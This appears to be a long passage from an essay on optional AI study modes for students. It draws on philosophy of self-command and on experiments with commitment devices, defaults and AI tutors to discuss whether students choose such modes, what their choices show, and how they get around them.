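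The condition of calm excludes strong emotion as well as fatigue. Schelling lists exhilaration, anger and religious fervour among the states in which people are "all there" but too much so, and in such moods they join the foreign legion or give their money away. Resolutions made in self-disgust are no more reliable. Schelling describes a smoker who grinds his cigarettes down the waste disposal, swears never to smoke again, and three hours later is out looking for an open shop. A student who gets a humiliating mark at noon and by one o'clock has chosen a mode that withholds direct answers in every subject also fails this condition, even though her resolution is virtuous and she did not make it late at night.

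A choice of mode shows what a person wants on reflection only if they would still endorse it after using the mode. Suppose a student turns on study mode in September, then finds that it makes ten-minute exercises take an hour even though she already understands the material. She would not choose it again but leaves it on out of pride. Her September choice is now weak evidence of what she wants.

Later gratitude can mislead too. Schelling's example is Captain Ahab in an old film of *Moby Dick*, whose men hold him down while the ship's blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg. Schelling first thought it obvious that in Ahab's place he would thank the men afterwards, but then he began to wonder what his thanks would prove. He imagines that the patient thanks everyone and then learns that his other leg needs the same treatment. Like the patient when he gives thanks, a student who praises study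 mode in June, after her exams, thinks the hard part is over. Her opinion in November, when she has just finished one difficult report and has another to write, would be better evidence.

A fair menu matters because institutions can pressure people into restraint that is supposed to be voluntary. Schelling was most impressed by the objection that if people could legally bind themselves, employers, judges and even school admissions officers would start to demand it. He thought lie-detector tests were a perfect example, since people assume that anyone who refuses one has something to hide. A university that made study mode optional but treated switching it off as a sign of cheating would create the same pressure. If a university requires the mode, students have no choice. The rule may still be good teaching, but the university can't cite a student's use of the mode as evidence that she wanted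 it.

Frankfurt would probably object that a person can act freely without having alternatives. His willing addict could not have resisted the drug, yet takes it "freely and of his own free will" because he wants to want it. Similarly, a student can wholeheartedly embrace a study mode that her university forces on her, but she and a resentful classmate would look identical in the usage data. The company needs to offer real alternatives to learn what its users want, even if a user could be free without them.

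People need to be able to revise their commitments because they can be wrong and circumstances change. Schelling imagines a man who has arranged to pay a penalty whenever he smokes, then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke. Similarly, locking study mode until the end of term would hinder a student who transferred to a course whose assignments required finished AI output. The present switch is too permissive, because it lets students leave study mode immediately at any hour.

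Schelling describes a delay, which falls between these. He imagines a device that causes pain when it detects nicotine, but that the smoker can disable with three hours' notice. Some people follow a similar rule on their honour. They are never more than three hours from a cigarette, which helps them avoid panic, and when they give notice they almost always withdraw it before the time is up. With the same delay on study mode, the student who pressed the button at 2 a.m. could have her analysis at 5 a.m., four hours before the deadline. If she still wanted it then, her choice would have lasted longer than a passing impulse, though she would also be more tired. Whether delays and locks respect what she wants is a separate question from how well they work in practice.

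Today's study mode can therefore meet the first four conditions for a thoughtful user, but not all of the last one. Her turning it on may well express a reflective preference, but her leaving it on or switching it off is weaker evidence of one.

### When 2 a.m. knows better

The conditions favour the earlier self, who may have been wrong. In September the student had never written a statistics report and couldn't know how long one would take. Schelling describes a patient who asks others to let him die in certain circumstances and to ignore any later plea. The patient then pleads that the earlier self "couldn't know what I know now", which is sometimes a good enough reason to override the earlier request.

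Being able to revise the choice lets her act on what she learns in October, but not on what she learns that night. She could write exceptions in advance, such as "unless a pass depends on it", but people tend to interpret exceptions creatively. When Schelling allowed himself tobacco only after the evening meal, he found himself reasoning tortuously on Thanksgiving afternoon and eating token sandwiches on the way home from skiing to justify having it sooner. A student with an exception for emergencies would probably count too many things as emergencies. She could instead let someone else decide. The first tactic listed in Schelling's *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice* is to give another person the car keys. Similarly, a friend who held the switch and was awake at the time could judge whether the emergency was real.

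Finishing the report may also really matter more at 2 a.m. than it did in September. The deadline is seven hours away, and missing it could harm her more than losing one night's practice. But a deadline also feels more important simply because it is close. If she would give the same advice about a report due next month, or to a classmate in the same position, her reasons don't depend on the pressure of the moment. She can also make an exception for one report and turn the mode back on tomorrow. She would then be setting aside her September decision for one night while keeping the policy, which is a much smaller reversal than turning the mode off might suggest.

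### Is there a true preference to find?

A more radical objection is that people who choose inconsistently have no underlying true preference. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise behavioural economists who picture a person as a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell. If that were right, economists could work out what the inner agent wants by removing the errors. Infante and colleagues reply that psychology gives no reason to believe this agent exists. A customer may pick cake when the cafeteria puts cake at the front, and fruit when it puts fruit there, without reasoning badly on either day. What the customer feels like eating depends on what is in view, and careful thought might not produce the same answer on both days.

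The student could be like that customer. Even if she thought calmly and with full information both times, she might reach different conclusions in September and at 2 a.m., because the relative appeal of learning and sleep really does vary. There would then be no single answer to what she would want on reflection.

The five conditions can still describe a procedure that the student could accept as a fair way to settle her disagreements with herself, but they no longer detect a hidden preference. Voters can accept an election in the same way, without believing that it reveals a single will of the people. Another fair procedure might have given a different result, so meeting the conditions doesn't justify a company's claim that study mode gives students "what they really want."

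In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2009) propose a way to measure welfare without choosing between a person's selves. They describe each decision as a set of options together with an "ancillary condition", such as the time of day or the order of the options. Option *x* is better for a person than option *y*, written *x* P\* *y*, only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the ancillary condition.

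Suppose the student can have hints (*h*), a complete answer (*a*), or an assistant that shuts down until morning (*s*). She picks *h* over *a* in September and *a* over *h* at 2 a.m., so neither is better than the other on this measure. If she never picks *s* at either time when *h* or *a* is available, then *h* P\* *s* and *a* P\* *s*. A company could conclude that shutting down would be worse for her than either alternative without deciding whether her September choice or her 2 a.m. choice reflects what she really wants. It could compare a three-hour delay with a term-long lock in the same way.

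However, the measure cannot rank hints against answers, which is the comparison the company most needs. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard choices when there is independent evidence of a mistake, for example if the student misread the button. Discarding everything she chooses after midnight would also produce a ranking, but the analyst would then be judging which of her selves to favour, which the measure was meant to avoid.

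### Preferences that the product helped to make

The way a menu presents modes can shape which one people prefer, as a cafeteria's layout can shape what they eat. If an assistant showed a large "Just give me the answer" button after every second wrong attempt, more students would leave study mode, but it would be hard to conclude that they all wanted to on reflection. Using a mode can also change the preferences by which a person judges it. A student who works through hints for a term may come to enjoy the work. If she gets finished answers instead, she may never learn to do without them and may conclude that she needs them. In either case, she could sincerely endorse the mode she had used.

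This would not trouble Frankfurt much. He argues, against Aristotle, that people are responsible for their characters because they take responsibility for them now, not because of how they acquired them. An obvious doubt, raised in the notes from Pomona College, is whether it matters if causes outside a person's control, such as upbringing, brought their desires into agreement.

Frankfurt may be right about responsibility. But when a company uses customers' approval as evidence for its product, that evidence is partly circular if the product produced the approval. In a fairer test, the student would learn beforehand how hints and answers might each change her, then spend a few weeks with each before choosing. Her preference would still be influenced, as everyone's is, but she would at least have tried both.

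### Reflective endorsement in AI alignment

In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues apply the same idea to reliance on AI. They accept that people will rely on Claude for some tasks, and say it matters whether a person would endorse that reliance on reflection. For example, one person who asks for code may not want to learn programming, while another may. So Claude should consider what the person intends and whether the dependence is in their long-term interest.

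Under this approach, Claude estimates a user's reflective preference from the conversation, while a mode lets the user state it. If the student has told Claude that she wants to learn statistics, Claude should treat her 2 a.m. request differently from a stranger's. But Claude can't see whether she has been calm, what she would have said in September or whether she needs the report to pass. OpenAI is more cautious in its Model Spec about acting on such guesses. A user who selects a mode supplies some of the missing evidence under either approach.

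Behaviour alone is poor evidence of what a person wants on reflection, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They model a person on a media platform as having an impulsive system and a forward-looking one. The impulsive system can keep the person scrolling after the forward-looking one would have stopped. Even platform operators who care only about users' welfare can therefore misjudge it if they infer it from how much people use the platform. A change in content that increases use can make people better or worse off, depending on the change.

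A company could make the same mistake with modes. If many students switch study mode off late at night, it might conclude that they dislike the mode and make it harder to find, when they may only find finished answers hard to resist. However, Kleinberg and colleagues identify the user's welfare with the forward-looking system, so their model already assumes that the students' choice in September is the one that reflects their welfare. Infante and colleagues would ask what justifies that assumption.

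Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values. They think AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles instead of preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. On this view, a student who turns on study mode in September is asking the AI to meet the standards a tutor should meet, and she does not need to have decided then what she would want on every later night.

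A good tutor wouldn't write a desperate student's report for her at 2 a.m., but wouldn't reply with yet another guiding question either. They might help her finish the section she understands and draft a request for an extension. That would help her more than either sticking rigidly to a rule or dropping it. It also means the student isn't the only one who decides what the mode should do, because her lecturer and classmates have a stake in how a tutor behaves too.

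## How many people turn optional modes on?

Study mode can only help students who turn it on, and AI companies have told the public very little about how many do. OpenAI has published a usage figure for one persona, which it has since withdrawn. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not appear to have published the share of users who turn on study mode, Guided Learning or Claude's learning mode. The remaining evidence is indirect, and comes from AI tutors in schools and universities and from older tools for self-restraint, such as savings accounts that lock the money away. The share of people who chose to use one of those older tools when offered it ranged from 11% to nearly 80%.

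### A figure for one persona

Nerdy, the withdrawn persona behind the goblins, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, according to OpenAI. The share of users who chose it could be higher or lower, because heavy users count for more in a share of responses. If each Nerdy user received twice as many responses as other people did, Nerdy users made up about 1.3% of all users. If they received half as many, they made up about 4.9%. ChatGPT had 800 million users in November 2025, so those shares would be about 10 million and 39 million people.

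The figure also doesn't measure how many people chose a persona of any kind. ChatGPT offered several, and OpenAI hasn't published figures for the others, so 2.5% is only a minimum for the share of responses written in a non-default persona. People who tried Nerdy for an afternoon and then switched back account for very little of that 2.5%.

### What the companies publish about study modes

OpenAI opened study mode to free and paying users alike, and most of them aren't studying, so take-up as a share of all users would be low even if every student used it. Take-up among people who bring coursework to ChatGPT would be more useful to know, and OpenAI does measure what those people do. OpenAI's August 2026 report, *Learning Never Stops*, counts more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework in the United States at the height of the school year. It also finds as many as 70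 million conversations a week, across all age groups, in which people tested themselves.

Those 70 million conversations don't show how often people use study mode, because anyone can ask ordinary ChatGPT for a quiz, and a conversation in study mode need not include one. According to the report, 58% of the self-testing conversations included the learner's own attempt and 51% included a request for practice. OpenAI says it can't yet tell how often people using ChatGPT for homework in general are practising productively and how often they want a quick answer.

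OpenAI also publishes regular usage statistics. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks down a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026 by topic, subscription plan, region and user age, but not by mode or persona.

Google has said slightly more about Guided Learning. Its *Our Approach to AI in Learning* names India as the top country for the mode, but India's population is so large that it could come first even if only a small share of its students used it. Google's *Powering India’s Next Generation with the Science of Learning* describes a randomised trial at a school in Lucknow, where teachers built Guided Learning into maths classes. In nearly three of every four conversations, students tried to improve their understanding instead of just pushing for an answer. That is encouraging, but the teachers had chosen the mode, so the trial doesn't show how many students would have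 picked it themselves. Anthropic promotes Claude's learning mode to students in *Navigating AI in education together*, but no usage figure for it seems to be public.

### What students say they want

Student surveys don't show how many people turn optional modes on. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 British undergraduates, which found that 95% used AI in some way and 12% had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work. The questions about usage cover tasks, such as summarising an article, but not modes.

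The poll suggests that some students might want a restraint mode. When asked what made them less likely to use AI for their studies, 20% of students chose "I will learn more if I do not use AI". Almost as many, 19%, said they were more likely to use it because they learned more with it. A student in the first group could turn on study mode, but could also avoid using AI, and a count of study mode users would miss students who did that.

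In another survey, *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), 330 students said how they would like an AI tutor to help. Of these, 65.6% chose hints that let them continue thinking, and only 3.0% wanted the correct answer. Study mode would be one of ChatGPT's most popular features if students acted on these preferences. But students can sincerely prefer hints in a survey, where they have no deadline, and still ask for the answer when they are working late to meet one.

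The closest published figure to a take-up rate for a restraint mode comes from a much smaller product. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants*, studied a course assistant in three computer science courses at the Colorado School of Mines in spring 2024. Students could choose a general mode, a practice mode that generated exercises, or a homework mode that gave hints and withheld answers. Of 12,060 conversations, 53.79% took place in homework mode. In the introductory course, the share was 68.40%.

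The share was high, at more than half, but students had limited freedom to choose otherwise. If a student asked a homework question in another mode, the software compared it with stored assignments and prompted the student to switch. It was also designed to respond with hints to any question it recognised as homework. A student who wanted a finished solution would have had to use another tool, and the data don't include that use. The figure also counts conversations, not students, and about a fifth of the conversations ended before anyone asked a question. Several of the researchers worked for the company that made the assistant.

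To measure take-up of study mode, OpenAI could report how many of the people who bring coursework to ChatGPT in a given month turn the mode on at least once. This should be feasible, since OpenAI already identifies coursework messages and has counted Nerdy's responses. It would also need to report what share of those people's coursework conversations took place in study mode, because turning it on once doesn't show regular use. It should separately count students whose parents or universities turned the mode on for them. A short survey of people who never used the mode could ask whether they had heard of it.

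### An AI tutor one click away

The best evidence on whether students use a restrained AI when they have one comes from *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), a two-year experiment in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The students were behind in maths and already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly picked one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a website of exercises and videos, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included other maths software.

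Khanmigo was configured to coach students without giving them answers. It was free, a teacher was in the room, and for most of the experiment students opened it by clicking an icon or a suggested prompt beside the exercise. In the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 students to records of their exercises, which allowed them to measure use in several ways:

| What they counted | Result |
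|---|---|
| Students who ever messaged Khanmigo | 96% |
| Days of practice on which the median student messaged it | 33% |
| Exercise sessions in which the median student messaged it | 14% |
| Sessions with a mistake in which the median student messaged it | 17% |

A company could advertise the first number and a critic could cite the third, and both would be accurate. The last is the most relevant to learning, because a student who has just made a mistake is the one a tutor could help most.

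When students did write, they rarely wrote much. Bare answers to Khanmigo's questions made up 39.4% of messages, the largest category. Another 24.2% were clicks on suggested prompts, and 12.6% were minimal replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The rest were off-task. Oreopoulos and Low point out that a bare answer might show minimal effort, but it might also be a natural response to a tutor that keeps asking questions.

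The programme raised maths scores by a small amount, about 0.06 standard deviations per school year. Earlier research would predict roughly the same gain from the same amount of practice on Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Among students who had Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills improved more, but those who chatted with it more did not improve more than students who had mastered a similar number of skills. The experiment can't separate the effect of the tutor from that of the practice, but students used the tutor so little that practice is the more likely explanation.

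Study mode users can choose between hints and answers, but students in the Khanmigo experiment could choose only between asking for hints and carrying on without help. Their low use of Khanmigo therefore doesn't show that they specifically disliked getting hints instead of answers. Some may have disliked typing, being seen to need help, or remedial maths.

Use of similar tools elsewhere has been mixed. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) found that 60.8% of 11,406 students at several universities used an AI tutor at least once, and those who did had a median of five sessions. The number of users peaked early in the semester and then fell, although the remaining users relied on it more and more. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of an AI tutoring programme in which students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions but averaged about two minutes a week in one school district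 and five in another.

By comparison, students need little encouragement to use an assistant without restrictions. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), giving some students ChatGPT accounts and allowing them to use AI for a learning task raised the share who used it by 65.9 percentage points. The students and the task differed from those in Tennessee, so the results aren't directly comparable, but it seems unlikely that students avoid restrained tutors just because they find chatbots unfamiliar.

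### Tools that people use to restrain themselves

Economists studied voluntary self-restraint long before AI modes existed. The best-known experiment is Ashraf, Karlan and Yin's *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), which tested a savings account at a bank in the Philippines. Customers who opened the account chose a date or a target amount, and could not withdraw their money until they reached it. The account paid no extra interest, so its only special feature was the restriction on withdrawals. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former customers and offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random, and 202 (28.4%) accepted. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account, including those who declined, than in the control group.

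More than seven in ten of the bank's customers turned this account down, though *Using generative AI to learn is like Odysseus untying himself* describes them as having "flocked to" it. The experiment is better evidence that a restraint can help a great deal even when most people don't want it.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman tested a harsher tool, also in the Philippines, in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010). Smokers could deposit their own money in an account for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed. The study involved about 2,000 smokers, and 11% of those offered the account signed up. Smokers offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and a surprise test at 12 months still found a difference. If the offer helped only the people who signed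 up, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points (3 divided by 0.11), and the average effect was small because so few signed up.

Phone limits were much less of a burden on users and far more popular. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and asked them to install an app that tracked their phone use. A randomly chosen group could also set daily limits for each app on their phones. Nearly 80% of that group set limits, though nobody paid them to. Over 12 weeks, the option to set limits reduced the group's use of social media, browsers and YouTube by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

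These limits are more like an optional mode than a locked bank account is, because people chose them on a screen and could change them later. But the participants had answered an advertisement and agreed to have their phone use tracked for weeks, so they were probably more interested in limits than the average phone owner. The app also showed them the option, whereas a student who opens ChatGPT to finish an essay may never see study mode.

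In March 2023, TikTok announced a daily limit of one hour for every user under 18, after which they would have to enter a passcode to keep watching. The limit was on by default, so nearly every teenager would have it without choosing it. In the company's own test, average use fell by about a minute and a half, from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, according to documents from a lawsuit by Kentucky's attorney general. NPR reported on the documents in October 2024 after faulty redactions left them readable. According to the same documents, TikTok planned to judge the feature partly by whether it improved public trust through media coverage. The company said the complaint took material out of context.

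### Why few people might choose a restraint

Low take-up has several possible causes, and each would call for a different response from a company. The 89% of smokers who didn't opt in may still have wanted to quit, and students who don't use study mode may still want to learn.

Some people don't turn on a mode because they don't need it. A student who always tries a problem before asking about it gains little from study mode, and one who types "give me a hint" into ordinary ChatGPT already gets the same help. If most people who ignore the mode are like this, low use isn't a problem. Others have never heard of the mode, and a more visible button would remedy that. Lack of awareness can't explain much of the refusal in the Philippine experiments, where staff presented the offer to each person, but it could easily explain low use of an AI mode that people have to look for.

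People may also know about a restraint, need it, and decline it because they overrate their own willpower. Allcott and colleagues concluded that their participants were only partly aware of their self-control problems. Overconfidence is a particular problem for the argument that users should choose their own AI, because the people who least understand their weakness will be the least likely to select a mode that protects them from it. Making the mode more noticeable wouldn't help a student who is sure that she'll only look at the answer after trying the problem herself.

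Finally, people can see their own weakness clearly and still refuse a restraint because their needs may change. A farmer, for example, might need the money in a locked account if a child falls ill. This reason should matter less for study mode, which is easy to switch off. But that also makes the mode less attractive to someone who wants to be held to a decision. A student who expects to give in late at night may see little point in a mode she can turn off as soon as she is tempted.

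Experiments could separate these explanations. If telling students about study mode sharply raised its use, then not knowing about it was part of the reason they weren't using it. To measure overconfidence, researchers could ask students to predict how often they would request full answers, then count how often they did. They could also offer some students a version that took an hour to switch off, to see whether they wanted more flexibility or less.

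### Why many people might choose one anyway

High take-up seems easier to interpret, since people presumably choose a restraint because they want it. Carrera, Royer, Stehr, Sydnor and Taubinsky tested this assumption with 1,248 gym members in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022). They offered members a choice between an unconditional payment, such as $80, and the same payment only if they visited the gym a certain number of times over the following weeks. The conditional option could never pay more, so the only sensible reason to choose it was to put pressure on oneself to exercise.

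Many people chose the contract to exercise more, and they did go to the gym more. The researchers also offered the same people the opposite contract, which paid only if they visited the gym fewer than a certain number of times. About half of those who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less. It is hard to think of a plan that would require both, so some participants had probably misunderstood the offers, chosen carelessly, or assumed that a contract from researchers must be good for them. Choosing a contract is therefore weaker evidence of demand for self-restraint than is usually assumed.

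Carrera and colleagues then checked whether people with weaker self-control were more likely to choose the contracts, and found little connection. Demand for the contracts fell when the researchers gave some participants information that made them more aware of their self-control problems. This suggests that some people had signed up because they were overconfident about meeting the target. The researchers estimated that offering the contracts left people worse off on balance, because those who missed the target lost money. Paying people for each visit could have raised attendance by the same amount more efficiently.

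A student who turns on study mode by mistake loses a few minutes rather than $80, so careless choices matter less. But because trying it risks so little, a count of clicks would include even more people who were merely curious. The 96% of Tennessee students who messaged Khanmigo at least once probably include many of them. OpenAI could use the gym experiment's method and offer students both study mode and a "finished answers only" mode with no explanations. If the same students tended to turn on both, their use of study mode would mostly reflect how they treat new buttons rather than how they want to learn.

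### What changes when the mode is on by default

The simplest way to raise take-up is to turn the mode on for everyone and let people opt out. In a classic study of American pensions, *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Madrian and Shea looked at a company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically. The plan included 86% of the employees hired under the new rule, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it. Both groups had the same right to join or leave. In 2019, Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for such an easy change, although the effect varied widely between studies.

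The long-run benefits of automatic enrolment can be much smaller than its effect on enrolment. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi and colleagues followed nine pension plans, accounting for people who withdrew their savings when they changed jobs. They estimated that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income.

There is also some evidence from ChatGPT. Until August 2025, users who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it replies, generally had to select one. GPT-5 could decide for them when to reason. Willison (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day then rose from less than 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Willison notes how few people had used the old menu. The launch also brought publicity and changed which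 models free users could reach, so the new default may not account for the whole increase.

If so few people would open a menu to get a more capable model, even fewer would probably open one to get a less helpful assistant. Few students are therefore likely to turn on study modes, whatever they want on reflection. Turning the modes on by default may not solve the problem. People have little reason to turn off a reasoning model, because it gives them a better answer after a short wait, but they have more reason to turn off study mode because it gives them more work.

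Khan Academy tried something close to this on 29 January 2026, during the Tennessee experiment, when it changed Khanmigo to open by itself shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students messaged it, even after they made mistakes. The new default removed a click, but students still had to think of something to ask. After the period covered by the experiment, Khan Academy redesigned the tutor to become active throughout practice.

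Defaults are most powerful when a person benefits by doing nothing. An employee enrolled in a pension plan by default saves a little every month even if she ignores it. A persona that changes the tone of every reply and a safe mode that filters content also require no effort from the user, so the pension evidence probably applies quite well to them, at least for how many people will keep the setting. A restraint mode requires the user to do something each time, and each guiding question is a new reason to leave. TikTok's limit had the same weakness, since it interrupted teenagers when they wanted to continue.

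When a mode is on by default, take-up also tells us less about how many people want it. If 80% of students left an opt-out study mode on, some would want it, some wouldn't care, and some wouldn't know that they could turn it off. Google now runs Gemini in Guided Learning on school accounts, and students can't turn it off, so every student who uses Gemini in Classroom will be using the mode. The useful measure there will be how much students use Gemini at all.

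## Do users stay in a restraining mode or get around it?

Bypass means getting help that a restraining mode is meant to withhold. A user can switch the mode off, stay in it but press the assistant for answers or ignore its hints, or turn to another tool. A student whose school has locked Gemini into Guided Learning, for example, can still ask it repeatedly for the answer or open ChatGPT on a phone. A company can count how often users switch a mode off and search its logs for demands for answers, but it usually can't see what a student types into a competitor's app.

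OpenAI and Google don't appear to have published how often students leave their study modes. The best evidence comes from university courses, mostly in programming and science, that ran their own AI assistants.

### Switching the restraint off

*Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants* (Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) studied 885 students on an introductory programming course with an AI assistant. The assistant explained concepts and syntax but was instructed not to write code. Once a student had started a chat, a button labelled "See Solution" lifted that restriction and produced the code with an explanation. The students used the assistant in one weekly lab with three short tasks. They had to write a function that tests whether a number is prime, fix one that looks for repeated values in a list, and fix one that adds up the values around a cell in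 a grid.

Half of them never pressed the button:

| Tasks on which the student used "See Solution" | Students | Average exam mark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 445 (50%) | 73 |
| One | 160 (18%) | 72 |
| Two | 158 (18%) | 73 |
| All three | 122 (14%) | 66 |

The marks come from supervised pen-and-paper exams. Only the students who used the button every time did worse, while those who used it once or twice scored about the same as those who never did. The lab tasks were worth 0.1% of the course grade, and seeing three solutions is unlikely to have lowered anyone's exam score by seven marks. More likely, students who were already struggling needed the solutions more. Kapoor and colleagues interpret the link the same way.

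The 50% figure is hard to apply to study mode. The guardrails in this study were on by default, and someone who deliberately turns on study mode may be more committed to it. The students also had permission to leave the guarded assistant, since the lecturer had demonstrated the solution button in class and they lost no marks for pressing it. The button gave better-informed as well as less restrained help, because it received the text of the task. The guarded assistant did not receive that text, because the researchers wanted students to practise describing their problems.

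Use of the button also depended on the task. It was 39% for the prime numbers and 38% for the grid, but only 17% for the repeated values. The instructions for the prime number task told students to begin by asking the chatbot to write the function, which it would refuse to do, so they probably prompted some students to press the button. In the other two tasks, students pasted in the faulty code, which gave the chatbot some of the context it lacked. The bug in the grid task appeared only at the edges of the grid and may have been harder to find.

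Afterwards, 839 students explained their choice. Among those who used the button, the most common reasons were being stuck and wanting to check their work. Others were short of time, or had already solved the problem and were curious how the AI would do it. A few admitted to a lapse, including one who wrote "I honestly just got lazy" and another who asked the researchers not to "give us the option to be lazy". Most of those who didn't use the button thought they would learn more by solving the problem themselves. Some felt that pressing it would be cheating, even though they had permission. Kapoor and colleagues don't say how many students gave each reason.

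Students cited deadlines, but their start dates give that explanation little support. About half used the button whichever day they started the lab. The exception was the 54 students who started on the day the lab opened, of whom 35% used it. Students who start early can still be short of time because of other courses, but last-minute panic can't explain most of the use. Data from one lab also can't show whether the habit grows over time. It seems to have grown in a study of chess learners, whose requests for AI help rose as the study went on.

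### Pressing for the answer or ignoring the hint

A student can get answers from ChatGPT's study mode without turning it off. When the mode launched, an OpenAI representative said it would eventually give direct solutions to someone who kept asking, according to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT’s new Study Mode is designed to help you learn*.

Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, looked for this kind of behaviour in 500 conversations from university courses. Of these, 400 came from four tutoring tools that guided students with questions and hints, and 100 from an unrestricted assistant. A language model picked out each message in which the AI offered guidance and classified the student's reply. A reply that engaged with the guidance scored 0, and one that demanded the answer or showed frustration scored 1. Sidestepping the guidance scored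 0.5, and a mixture of engagement and resistance 0.25. The resistance score is the total divided by the number of times the AI offered guidance:

resistance = (demands + 0.5 × sidesteps + 0.25 × mixed replies) ÷ offers of guidance

Users resisted guidance from the four restrained tools about as much as they resisted it from the unrestricted assistant, which sometimes offered guidance too. The average resistance scores were 0.227 for the restrained tools and 0.223 for the unrestricted assistant. A student given ten hints would score about the same by working with six, demanding the answer after one, sidestepping two and half-engaging with the last, since (1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 1) ÷ 10 = 0.225.

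Kobler and colleagues also report that 49.0% ignored the guidance, 20.8% reworded their question to avoid it and 18.3% asked directly for the answer. The paper doesn't state what these are percentages of, but they almost certainly describe how students evaded guidance when they did so. The classifier recorded a strategy only for replies that it had already judged to be resisting or sidestepping. And if the three strategies together had made up 88% of all replies, the resistance score would have been at least 0.44, about twice the 0.227 that the researchers found. Leaving mixed replies aside, that score means that students evaded between 23% and 45% of the guidance. The lower figure would apply if they always demanded the answer and the higher one if they always sidestepped.

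On that reading, most evasion involves no explicit request for the answer. A student who gets a guiding question about an enzyme ignores it and types the next question on the worksheet. A company that searched its logs for "just tell me the answer" would miss about four-fifths of the evasion.

A stricter tool may provoke more resistance. The same biochemistry students used two of the tools in turn. The first gave answers when pressed but always added a question, and its resistance score was 0.156. The second insisted on a longer Socratic dialogue, and its score was 0.326. However, students used the second tool later in the semester, when they were more tired and had exams ahead, and it covered different material. The second tool's instructions also allowed it to explain the answer to anyone who stayed stuck, so a student could presumably get the answer by typing "I don't know" a few times.

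With this second tool, 59.7% of the semester's use fell in a single exam week. The most evenly used of the four restrained tools still had 41.1% of its use in one week, while the unrestricted assistant, which its course had built into the weekly assignments, had no such peak. Kobler and colleagues call the pattern crisis management. That seems harsh, since students are supposed to revise before exams and one of the tools offered practice with past exam questions. But it means students often use a restrained tool when they have the least patience for the restraint. In assessment periods their messages were 36% to 96% shorter.

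Designers can build a mode that users can't loosen by pleading. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes a tutor in which a separate component decides how much help to allow without reading the student's messages. Only an instructor can unlock the full solution. But the tutor's designers also count refusing too often as a failure, because students who give up on it go back to unguarded chatbots.

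### Rules that nothing enforces

Instead of using a mode, students could follow rules for using an ordinary assistant. Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Access*, during a four-week summer course in probability and statistics at the University of Tehran. They divided 50 students into three groups with similar first-week scores, rather than at random. Two groups practised with the same AI model on the same platform, and the third practised without AI. One AI group could use the model freely. The other received training, weekly reminders and six rules, but nothing stopped them from asking for a complete solution.

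Three raters then read 67 transcripts from 32 students. The guided group followed 3.21 of the six rules on average. The unrestricted group followed 2.43 without having been given any rules, so training and weekly reminders had added less than one rule on average.

The results for individual rules look more dramatic:

| Rule | Unrestricted | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for reasoning before answers | 22% | 100% |
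| Ask for concepts to be explained | 96% | 100% |
| Ask for hints one step at a time | 7% | 41% |
| Practise actively and recall the material | 11% | 26% |
| Check what the AI says | 30% | 41% |
| Use the AI ethically | 59% | 70% |

The researchers calculated these percentages after regrouping students by how they had used the AI. They moved two guided students who had not used it in the guided way to the left-hand column, and two unrestricted students who had used it that way to the right-hand column. This regrouping creates part of each gap, and the 100% doesn't show that everyone who received the first rule obeyed it.

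Even in the redrawn guided group, fewer than half asked for hints one step at a time, which takes patience, while nearly everyone in both groups asked for explanations, which most people want anyway. A study mode provides step-by-step hints by default, so a mode may be most useful for the rules that people find hardest to keep by themselves.

The redrawn guided group also did best on the last quiz, which everyone took without AI. It scored 16 points more than the unrestricted group and 23 more than the no-AI group. The 16-point gap could be due to chance, and students who follow rules are probably more diligent to begin with. The differences on the final exam were not statistically significant.

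### Opening another tool

In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) gave 132 students on an introductory Python course essentially the same three tasks that Kapoor and colleagues had used, but no exit button. They randomly assigned each student one of four assistants, all of which withheld complete solutions. Two gave short, direct explanations and two were Socratic, meaning they only asked guiding questions. In each pair, one assistant had access to the task and the student's code, while the other had access only to the chat.

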